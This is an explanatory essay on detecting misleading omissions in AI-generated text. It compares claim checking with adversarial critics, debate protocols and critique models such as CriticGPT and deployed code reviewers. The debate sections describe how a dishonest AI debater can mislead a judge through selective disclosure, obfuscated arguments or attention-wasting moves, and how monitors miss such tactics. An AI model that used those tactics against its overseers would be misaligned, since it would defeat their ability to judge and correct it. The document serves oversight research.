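# Using adversarial critics to supply what a text leaves out, alongside claim checking

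## Why checking every sentence can miss what a text leaves out

Claim checking tests whether a text is accurate. A person or program splits the text into separate factual statements and checks each one against evidence. Researchers built automated versions mainly to catch false statements that language models mix into otherwise correct answers.

Checking every sentence can miss a misleading text, because a text can mislead even when every statement in it is true. This can happen when the author leaves out a fact that would change what a reasonable reader concludes. Such a missing fact is a material omission, and a true claim that misleads without it is a half-truth. One proposed remedy is to add a critic, either a second model or a person, who states what is wrong with the text or missing from it. A judge, who may also be a person or a model, then reads the text with the critique and gives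 a verdict. In some versions, which researchers call debate, two models argue against each other before the judge.

### How claim checking works

Much of the current practice goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies and wanted a number for the accuracy of each one. A single verdict on a whole biography would have told them little, and even the sentence was too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported with unsupported information. Their procedure has four steps:

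1. Split. A language model rewrites the text as a list of "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information.
2. Retrieve. For each atomic fact, a search program fetches relevant passages from a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia.
3. Verify. A language model reads the passages and the fact, and answers true or false.
4. Score. The program divides the number of supported facts by the number of all facts in the list.

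A biography in which 24 of 30 atomic facts are supported scores 80%. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58%. Human annotation cost $4 per biography, and the best automated variants came within two percentage points of the human annotators' average scores.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and kept the four steps but replaced Wikipedia with the open web. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model breaks the answer into individual facts, searches for each one, and judges it by the results. This is thorough but requires many web searches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 107 per text for SAFE and 36 for FActScore, many of them fetching the same pages again for neighbouring claims.

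Their own system, EAVer, shows where the method stood in September 2026. A single trained model groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group, writes a short note on what it found, and uses that note for all the claims in the group. This takes about three searches per text. On a human-annotated test set, EAVer reached a macro-F1 of 74, compared with 62 for SAFE. Macro-F1 combines missed errors and false accusations into one score and gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. EAVer still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims as supported, while SAFE accepted 66%.

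Developers use the same approach on their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the share of claims in ChatGPT's answers that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error, as judged by a grading model with web access. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI search agents, defines factuality as the share of extracted claims that are correct.

Everything in that fraction comes from the text under test. A fact that the author left out is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so omitting it doesn't lower the score, and omitting a doubtful fact can raise it. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score measures only precision and gives every atomic fact the same weight, and they warned that it may not suit human writing that involves "intentional or implicit deception". They also gave the example of a machine-written biography of Mary I of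 England. The biography says that her father's annulment of his marriage removed her from the line of succession and that she had to live with being declared illegitimate. It never explains how she got back into the succession and became queen, which is the part a reader would most want to know.

SAFE's measure, F1@K, does include a term for completeness, but that term only gives credit for reaching a preferred number of supported facts. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this number comes from the length of answer people prefer, and *FactAlign* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that the user wants a certain amount of information. Replacing the sentence on how Mary regained her place with a true sentence about her music lessons would therefore leave the score unchanged.

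### A true claim about unemployment

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) illustrates the problem with a politician who says that unemployment under the present administration is at its lowest in fifty years, "demonstrating that our economic policies are working".

Splitting this yields one checkable claim, that the unemployment rate is at a fifty-year low under this administration. The remark about policies working is a judgement, and claim checkers tend to set judgements aside. FActScore assumes facts that nobody would dispute, and its successor VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Retrieval finds the official labour statistics, which put the rate at 3.5%, the lowest in 50 years. These support the claim, so in the illustration a standard verification model returns the verdict "true".

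The text leaves out that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, without benefits or security. It also leaves out that labour-force participation stayed low, with many discouraged workers no longer counted. The second omission affects what the 3.5% means, because the unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who have work or are looking for it. If 95 people have jobs and 5 are looking, the rate is 5%. If two of those five give up, the rate falls to 3 out of 98, about 3.1%, even though nobody has found a job.

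More careful checking would not have helped here. Neither missing fact contradicts the figure of 3.5%, so a checker that retrieved both would still have to mark the statement as supported. The facts undermine the conclusion that listeners draw from the figure, but that conclusion is not one of the claims the checker evaluates. Taking both facts into account, Tang and colleagues change the verdict to "half-true".

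The example is the authors' own and a little neat, but the pattern also appears in real political argument. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, takes a case from a FactCheck.org analysis. A post gave accurate figures for changes in a US poverty measure under two presidents, and encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had raised it. The comparison gave too little attention to the pandemic and its temporary relief programmes. Yi defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true.

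### Deceptive texts made of true statements

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness directly in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with its source text, and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, list each summary's events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events, and GPT-4o-mini then retold them one by one, instructed that each new event happened after those already told. The result is a fluent story in which every event is real but the causes are wrong. In the paper's example, a man's violence comes before the breakup and before the woman goes out with someone else. In the rearranged version, the outing comes first and seems to have provoked him. Human annotators examined 200 of these texts and found that at least 96% at every level of difficulty had changed the meaning, while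 at least 98% had kept the events intact.

The researchers then measured how often a checker gives the honest summary a higher score than the deceptive one. This measure, AUC-ROC, is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect separation. FActScore got 50.45 because it gave high scores to honest and deceptive texts alike. GPT-4o-mini, the model that checked claims within FActScore, got 64.23 when it compared the whole summary with the source and rated it.

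That gap of about 14 points is the most telling result, since the model was the same both times. Splitting a text into separate facts loses the order of events, and a stronger model could not recover it from the list. But a current model might score much higher than 64.23 when reading the whole text, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model in 2025. Zheng, Lapata and Pan also tried to repair the list by having a checker compare the order of events in the text with the order in the source. This method, DoveScore, reached 65.25, only about one point better than plain reading.

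These texts mislead by arrangement, though, while the unemployment claim misleads by omission. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, defines omission as a failure to provide relevant true information, and "pragmatic distortion" as true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. The difference matters for detection because a misleading order is present on the page, whereas an omission leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*.

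They measured the difficulty with 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a particular fact from the meeting, and the other lacked it. The best conventional detector they tried, a small language model that judges whether the summary implies the fact, scored 0.640 on the same measure (here from 0 to 1), even though it was given the fact. Their own method changes the fact in the source document and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. It scored between 0.764 and 0.825, but fell to about 0.6 after a correction for the effect of rewording alone. All the models were small. The more basic limit is that somebody has to name the fact first, because the researchers place the choice of which facts to look for outside their method.

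### What a critic has to find

A critic is asked to say what a reader would wrongly conclude from the text and which missing fact would correct that, rather than being given a list of claims to check. A complaint that a text omits something it should include is called a coverage critique. Making the critic an opponent of the author, with something to gain from exposing a gap, is meant to motivate a search that a neutral reader might not bother to make.

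The critic's question is harder than the claim checker's because the search has no natural end. The biographies in Min and colleagues' study contained 26 to 41 atomic facts on average, depending on the model, and the checker was done after the last one. There is no such limit on the facts a text omits. The unemployment claim also omits the rate in every town, the ages of the people hired, the size of the survey sample and the history of the statistics office. Every text has to omit almost everything, so only material omissions count. To recognise one, the critic must work out what the text leads readers to believe, find a fact that bears on that belief, and decide whether it would change many minds.

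Yi gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, public claims with a little context and no further evidence. The models could often recover the conclusion a reader would probably draw, but they had much more trouble identifying how the claim misled, particularly when the answer depended on missing information. A critic therefore probably needs sources beyond the text, because close reading alone will not reveal facts such as how many people stopped looking for work.

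People can decide in advance what is material if someone funds the work. For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), models and human experts listed what a complete answer should contain for each of 1,813 everyday questions. They sorted the items into three tiers: critical to the answer (weighted 0.6), valuable (0.3) and background (0.1). For some questions the list is deliberately loose. An answer about dishes that use a certain ingredient may only have to name two out of seven, so leaving out any particular dish is not a fault. The best of 14 models scored 58.7%. The approach works because the question determines what belongs in the answer. A speech or a press release answers no fixed question, so its critic has to decide what is material each time.

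Some complaints will therefore be worthless. They fall into four kinds, which the unemployment claim can illustrate:

| Kind of complaint | Example |
|---|---|
| False | "The rate was really 6%." The official statistics put it at 3.5%. |
| Already answered in the text | "There is no comparison with earlier years." The claim compares the rate with the past half-century. |
| True but minor | "Job growth was particularly strong in hospitality and retail." |
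| True and material | "Many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count." |

A critic's complaint succeeds only if it is both true and material. Fact-checking the critic will remove false complaints, and rereading the text will remove those it already answers. True but minor complaints, or nitpicks, are harder to remove because they pass both checks. Tang and colleagues list the remark about hospitality and retail among the facts missing from the claim, but do not count it as critical. They count a missing fact as critical if it would significantly alter the plausibility of the message the claim implies. If the politician had boasted of growth in every industry, a concentration of new jobs in hospitality and retail might well have been material.

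### Detection, false alarms and precision

Three numbers describe how well a critic does. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of flawed texts that the critic flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound texts that the critic flags. Precision is the share of the critic's flags that identify a real flaw. A critic can raise a false alarm without saying anything false, for example by making an accurate nitpick about a fair text, if the nitpick counts as a flag.

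A critic's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends partly on how common misleading texts are. If 100 of 1,000 texts are misleading, a critic with a 60% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate will flag 60 misleading texts and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Only 60 of its 330 flags are then correct, a precision of 18%.

In general, if p is the share of misleading texts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

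precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When most texts are sound, reducing false alarms can improve a critic's precision more than improving detection. Raising detection from 60% to 100% without changing the false-alarm rate increases precision to only 27%. If detection stays at 60% but the false-alarm rate falls to just under 7%, half of all flags are right. The calculation also counts every flag on a misleading text as correct, even if the critic gives the wrong reason. In practice, a critic may flag the unemployment claim because of hospitality jobs and never mention the discouraged workers.

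The same arithmetic makes it hard to apply test results to ordinary use. Many experiments use equal numbers of flawed and sound texts. With 500 of each, the critic above makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so its precision is 67%, even though its ability hasn't changed. Collections drawn from fact-checkers' archives contain an even larger share of flawed claims, because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look suspicious. Of the 2,000 political claims in the test set that Tang and colleagues built, 93 are labeled "true", so a false-alarm rate measured on that set is based on only those 93 claims.

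## Why a rival might reveal what an author withholds

Economists have studied whether a seller who is allowed to stay silent, but not to lie, can mislead a buyer. Two papers from 1981 concluded that a sufficiently suspicious buyer cannot be misled, even without a critic's help. Most readers know much less than that buyer, so they benefit from a rival who reveals what the author withholds.

### Silence as bad news

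Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie on the label, because anyone can open the box after the sale and count.

Suppose the seller leaves the label blank. A seller with three apples in the box would have written "at least three" to get a higher price. The same goes for every number above zero, so buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Similarly, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers pay only for the worst box that fits the label, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

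In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. But Milgrom pointed out that this relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the reports themselves.

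The apple buyer knows that there is exactly one number to disclose, but a newspaper reader who sees the politician's claim about unemployment may never have heard of discouraged workers, and so won't notice that they are missing. The argument also weakens if the seller may not have counted the apples, because a blank label could then mean that the seller doesn't know the number. Readers can't fix the problem by distrusting every omission, because they would then distrust fair and misleading texts alike.

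### Rivals with opposed interests

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties can make up for a reader's naivety or lack of information. In general it can't, and several parties may still leave important facts undisclosed. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, the reader needs less prior knowledge and less strategic sense. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires that, whatever the facts turn out to be, at least one informed party wants them known.

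In an invented example with four facts, a council is deciding whether to renew a bus company's contract. The councillors are naive. They add up points for the facts they hear, renew if the total is above zero, and never consider that there may be facts they haven't heard.

| Fact | Points for renewal |
|---|---|
| Passenger numbers rose by a quarter | +4 |
| Complaints fell | +1 |
| The cost per passenger doubled | −3 |
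| Half the buses fail the new emissions limits | −3 |

The four facts add up to −1, so the council should not renew. The company's brochure mentions only the rise in passengers and the fall in complaints. Both statements would pass a claim check, but those two facts alone add up to +5.

If a rival company also wants the route and knows the same facts, it gains by mentioning the cost, which lowers the total to +2, and then the emissions, which lower it to −1. Neither company has anything left to add that would help it, and the council reaches the right decision without having suspected either of them. The result would be the same if the rival had written first, because the total would have stood at −6 and the bus company would have supplied the two missing facts.

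This depends on the rival wanting the opposite outcome. A firm that hopes to sell fuel to the bus company might know all four facts, but it would also want the contract renewed, so it would keep quiet about the cost and the emissions.

### Debate between two models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest of this kind for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say experiments have to settle whether this holds in each setting.

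Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply supplies something the previous statement left out and changes the judge's mind. The debaters never discuss beaches or average temperatures, but if both play well, one line of argument is evidence about all the others, because a debater with a better line would have taken it.

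Irving and colleagues made this precise by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the judge with a fast program H that reads a question q and the debate and returns 1 if Alice's side is right. In a two-step debate Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where x is her opening and y is Bob's reply. Longer debates add further pairs of "there is" and "for every". With enough turns, perfect play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. A judge who merely checks one model's answer covers only the class NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

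Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, she must be lying about at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The method finds a false statement because the counts for the parts have to add up to the total. An omitted fact leaves no such sum to check, so the method helps less with half-truths than with false statements.

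The paper's experiment is closer to the problem of omission, because a debater could mislead only by choosing what to show. The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from four or six pixels picked at random from the pen strokes, and it never saw a whole image. Two search programs that could see the image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could misreport a pixel.

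| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | Debate, liar must commit to one wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The headline result is the rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the judge chose among all ten digits when it saw random pixels, and only between the two claimed digits when the liar had to commit to one in advance. The middle column gives a closer comparison with random pixels, since the judge there also chose among ten digits. Accuracy rose by about 12 points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though a liar chose half of the pixels. Making the liar commit in advance added about 25 more points with four pixels and 15 with six.

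Most of the lies that still worked were of one type, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels from the strokes. To show that a digit is not an 8, the honest debater would have had to reveal a blank spot where an 8 has ink, which the rule didn't allow.

### Four conditions

A critic will reveal a material omission only if the critic has the missing fact, the judge can verify it, the author and critic have opposed interests, and attention is not scarce. The bus example was designed to meet all four conditions.

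A rival can reveal an omitted fact only if it knows that fact. If it has never heard about the emissions, the total stops at +2 and the council renews the contract. Both debaters in the pixel experiment saw the whole image. Irving and colleagues gave them this extra knowledge as a stand-in for superior intelligence, so that the researchers could study debate before models outperformed their judges. To reveal an omission, though, a rival needs the knowledge itself. A model reviewing a press release has the release, its training and whatever it can look up, so even a brilliant one may not know what the company's own engineers found.

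Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never shown. But the judge doesn't always have to look. In an informal game they ran with people, two debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. A debater who let the other's claim about a pixel stand, instead of revealing that pixel, in effect admitted that the claim was true. Facts that take expertise to understand are harder to verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose ulcer research would help patients choose between doctors, but explaining it to them would take years of medical training. A judge may also reject a true fact because it conflicts with what they already believe, a risk that Irving and colleagues discuss at length.

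A developer can give an author and a critic opposed interests by rewarding one model whenever the other loses. But the critic is then rewarded for persuading the judge even if the judge ends up poorly informed, and a false objection may persuade as well as a true one. Adding more critics can also reduce what each one discloses. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing facts is costly, each party may reveal less because it expects others to reveal more, which can leave the reader worse off than with fewer informants.

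Suppose the council has attention for only one fact from each company. The bus company picks the passenger numbers (+4), the rival picks one of its two facts (−3 each), and the total is +1. The council renews the contract, even though both sides knew everything and told the truth. In Milgrom's version with a single salesman, a buyer who can take in only k facts will hear the k most favourable to the product.

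*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which each side reveals true facts to a judge who updates correctly on each one but will hear only N facts per side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets it right, but if it depends on N + 1, the verdict is as wrong as possible in the worst case. A dishonest debater can also use up the judge's limited attention by raising a real but unlikely-looking problem that has an equally unlikely-looking, real solution, because the honest debater then has to use a turn explaining the solution.

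### When should the critic stop?

The holiday debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. This rule is reasonable for choosing between Alaska and Bali, but much less useful for deciding whether an article leaves out too much.

The economic models don't distinguish important omissions from nitpicks. In Grossman's market, the seller discloses the exact number of apples because even one more apple raises the price and disclosure costs nothing. Among rivals, one of them has a reason to mention any fact that would move the reader even slightly. A theorem that everything will be disclosed therefore doesn't help decide what to include in a text that has to be short.

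Kovařík and Carey do offer a stopping rule for a special case. It applies when each fact is independent evidence whose weight adds to the total, much as in the bus example, and the debaters present their strongest facts first. If the losing debater's last fact was worth 1 point, that debater can gain at most 3 more points in three turns. If the debater is 5 points behind with three turns left, the judge can stop without affecting the result.

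Half-truths often break the assumption of independence. For example, nobody can weigh the number of discouraged workers separately from the unemployment rate and then add it on. The rule also needs a fixed question and a fixed limit on turns. A judge can use it to determine when the winner is certain, but not whether an omission is serious enough to mention.

Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, so a critic could concede that a text is fair. They also suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the other side has exposed it. The judge must decide where to draw the line between misleading and merely incomplete.

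### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the honest side knows that something is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into many difficult subclaims, at least one of which is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest side may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but lose because it has no particular step to attack. Debaters in the earlier experiments arrived at such arguments without prompting.

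An earlier remedy required the debater to write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. That gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge has to read only a small part of the argument.

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the argument has a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can assign cautious probabilities, and Alice can't show that any particular one is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win this way on average, using not much more computation than Alice.

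The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Alice is only guaranteed to win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Take an argument with 100 necessary steps that fail independently. If each step is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely. At 99% per step, it is only about 37% likely, and few judges could tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. Alice would have to find a more stable argument, for instance by adding independent tests of the same conclusion, and for some true claims she may not be able to find one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

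Bob can win without knowing the missing fact, but then he can tell the reader less. In the unemployment example, he could assign a low probability to the step from "the rate is low" to "our policies are working" and challenge the politician to defend it. The reader would learn that the step is doubtful but might never hear about the discouraged workers.

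## Critique models that help people review summaries and code

The simplest use of a critic has one round of critique, with no reply from the author, and a person decides. The method began with two OpenAI studies, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Their models are now several generations old, so the study designs are more relevant today than the percentages they reported. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have used AI reviewers on real code, and most of the newer evidence concerns code rather than prose.

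### Training a critic on summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked with short summaries that answer a question about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Hired labelers produced more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and the web. The researchers then trained a language model on human examples of five linked tasks:

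1. Answer. Read the passage and the question, and write the summary.
2. Judge the answer. Say yes or no to whether the summary has a flaw.
3. Criticise. State a flaw in words.
4. Rate the critique. Say yes or no to whether it is valid and helpful.
5. Revise. Rewrite the summary to deal with the critique.

A single model learned all five, so the critic should know about any mistake that the author knew about. (Revision can also do harm, and the smallest models were especially bad at it when they had to revise every answer.)

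In one of the paper's examples, a story's narrator describes a quiet king who never gives orders, does the work himself and takes the narrator adventuring. The passage ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The answer to a question about the setting describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The critique reads: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." This adds a fact that changes how a reader pictures the kingdom and the king, without disputing either.

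Most of the model's critiques were coverage critiques like these, and only a minority pointed out something inaccurate or badly written. The study is therefore more relevant to omissions than most later work, which largely counts errors. Coverage critiques were probably common partly because they are easy to make, since a summary of a few sentences leaves out most of the passage.

### Did the critiques help people?

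In the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a question, a summary and a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and asked them for as many different critiques as they could think of. Half of the labelers worked alone. The others also saw up to eight different critiques from the model, in order of how helpful the model rated them. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

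Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one in good faith and one with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. People reviewed each summary either with or without help, which made six conditions. Six people worked on each question, one per condition, and none had read the passage before.

Labelers with help wrote about 50% more critiques than labelers without help, in nearly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labelers without help, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. The largest increases were in minor critiques and coverage critiques, but labelers with help also reported more major and critical flaws, and more inaccuracies.

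Careless labelers who clicked on whatever the model offered could also have produced those results, since they would write more critiques, give lower ratings and take little extra time. Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. A summary has no answer key, so we can't tell from the counts alone whether labelers adopted valid critiques of poor summaries or misleading critiques of good ones.

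Whoever planted a flaw in a misleading summary also wrote a critique describing it. That person later checked whether other labelers had found the flaw and judged whether their remaining critiques were valid. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, give or take five points each. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of critiques valid with help and 73% without, so the extra critiques weren't noticeably worse than the ones people wrote unaided.

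A longer list with the same share of bad critiques contains more of them. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. If the percentages cover the same critiques, invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, labelers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

The experiment also couldn't measure a false-alarm rate for sound summaries, because nobody had established which summaries were sound. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques labelers adopted were nitpicks. When two labelers compared the same critiques, they agreed on which was more helpful only about 75% of the time. The task also wasn't very hard, since labelers had the whole passage in front of them and needed up to about ten minutes.

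### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model can tell whether a summary has a flaw without being able to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between these two abilities by using each to choose between summaries.

The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question. One method picks the summary that the model considers less likely to be flawed. The other has the model criticise both, asks a person how severe each critique is, and picks the summary with the milder critique. Labelers then rate the chosen summaries. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

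This happened with summaries, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Larger models got better at criticising their own work, even though that work became harder to fault, but they also got better at recognising flaws. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the result was reversed, and critiques were the better guide.

A positive gap can arise even when the model has detected no specific omission to report. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a labeler's writing style and predict that this person's summaries tend to be poor. Such a prediction can help rank summaries, but it gives a reader nothing to check. A warning that a press release "probably leaves something out" would be similarly hard to act on.

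### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to Python code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family that wrote critiques usually made up of several comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. The 2022 critic had been trained to imitate human examples, whereas CriticGPT was trained on ratings. Contractors scored critiques, a second model learned to predict the scores, and CriticGPT was trained to earn high scores.

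Most of the training code contained bugs that contractors had added by hand. A contractor edited ChatGPT's answer to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the code three times, and were supposed to make the bug harder to find if the critic caught it every time.

In one example, a function should create n separate empty lists. The contractor replaces the function's working line with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but creates one list and refers to it n times. Anything a user adds to one list then appears in all of them.

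The planted bugs served the same purpose as the misleading summaries. Raters agreed with each other much more often when they knew of a specific bug to look for, and critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests. But before the researchers added a search step, training on planted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. A critic of prose that trains on planted omissions could likewise learn to ignore the kinds that are rarely planted.

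Raters compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained at least one nitpick or at least one "fake problem". They also rated how concise it was and how good it was overall.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, who were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The 63% figure is closer to ordinary use, but a person had already caught each of those bugs once, so they were easier to catch than average. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human shortfall mainly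 to shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar software libraries.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique instead of a blank form. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, no better than CriticGPT did by itself. The team critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than those people wrote alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

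The critic's ability to explain a bug also differed from a model's ability to recognise one, this time in the critic's favour. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Thoroughness against invented faults

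A critique with ten complaints is more likely to include the real bug than a critique with two, but it is also more likely to include an invented bug or a nitpick. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets its user choose how many invented bugs and nitpicks to accept in exchange for catching more real bugs.

For each piece of code, the procedure produces 28 candidate critiques by forcing the critic to quote further passages and comment on them. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

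r + λ·n

where r is the quality score predicted by the rating model, n is the number of passages the critique quotes, and λ is a weight that the user sets. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. With λ at 0.1 the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, and with λ at 0.3 the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. At the study's usual setting, the chosen critique quoted four passages on average.

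Raising λ made critiques more thorough but also produced more spurious complaints. No search setting matched a person working with CriticGPT on both measures. McAleese and colleagues say that they don't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, and that the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was still "quite high".

Finding more bugs doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, only one of which worked. They couldn't run the code, and having a critique of each solution didn't significantly help them choose. The researchers suspect the critic had too little computing time, since they sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique per solution. They also note that a single critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange such as a debate.

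### Why deployed reviewers put precision first

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. According to the paper, CriticGPT influenced the methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given a short piece of code in isolation, while the new reviewer can search the whole code base and run programs, which helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

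They deliberately gave up some detection in return for precision, because people stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. A comment should appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 10. A comment with probability P of being right is then worth 60P − 5 − 10(1 − P) minutes, so it is worth making if P is above about 21%. A remark about a typo that saves 3 minutes is worth −2 minutes even if it is certain to be right. Unlike the models of debate and disclosure, this formula gives a critic a reason to leave out true nitpicks, but someone still has to estimate how much time each comment would save.

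How many false alarms are acceptable depends on who receives the critique. OpenAI accepts more of them from automated checks during the training of code-writing models, in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. Those checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted.

By October 2025 the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change. The shares of comments that led to changes are only rough guides to precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody has a list of the bugs that the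 reviewer missed.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a product in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings in a separate step to remove false positives, and rank the rest by severity. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this doesn't count findings they ignored. An average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25.

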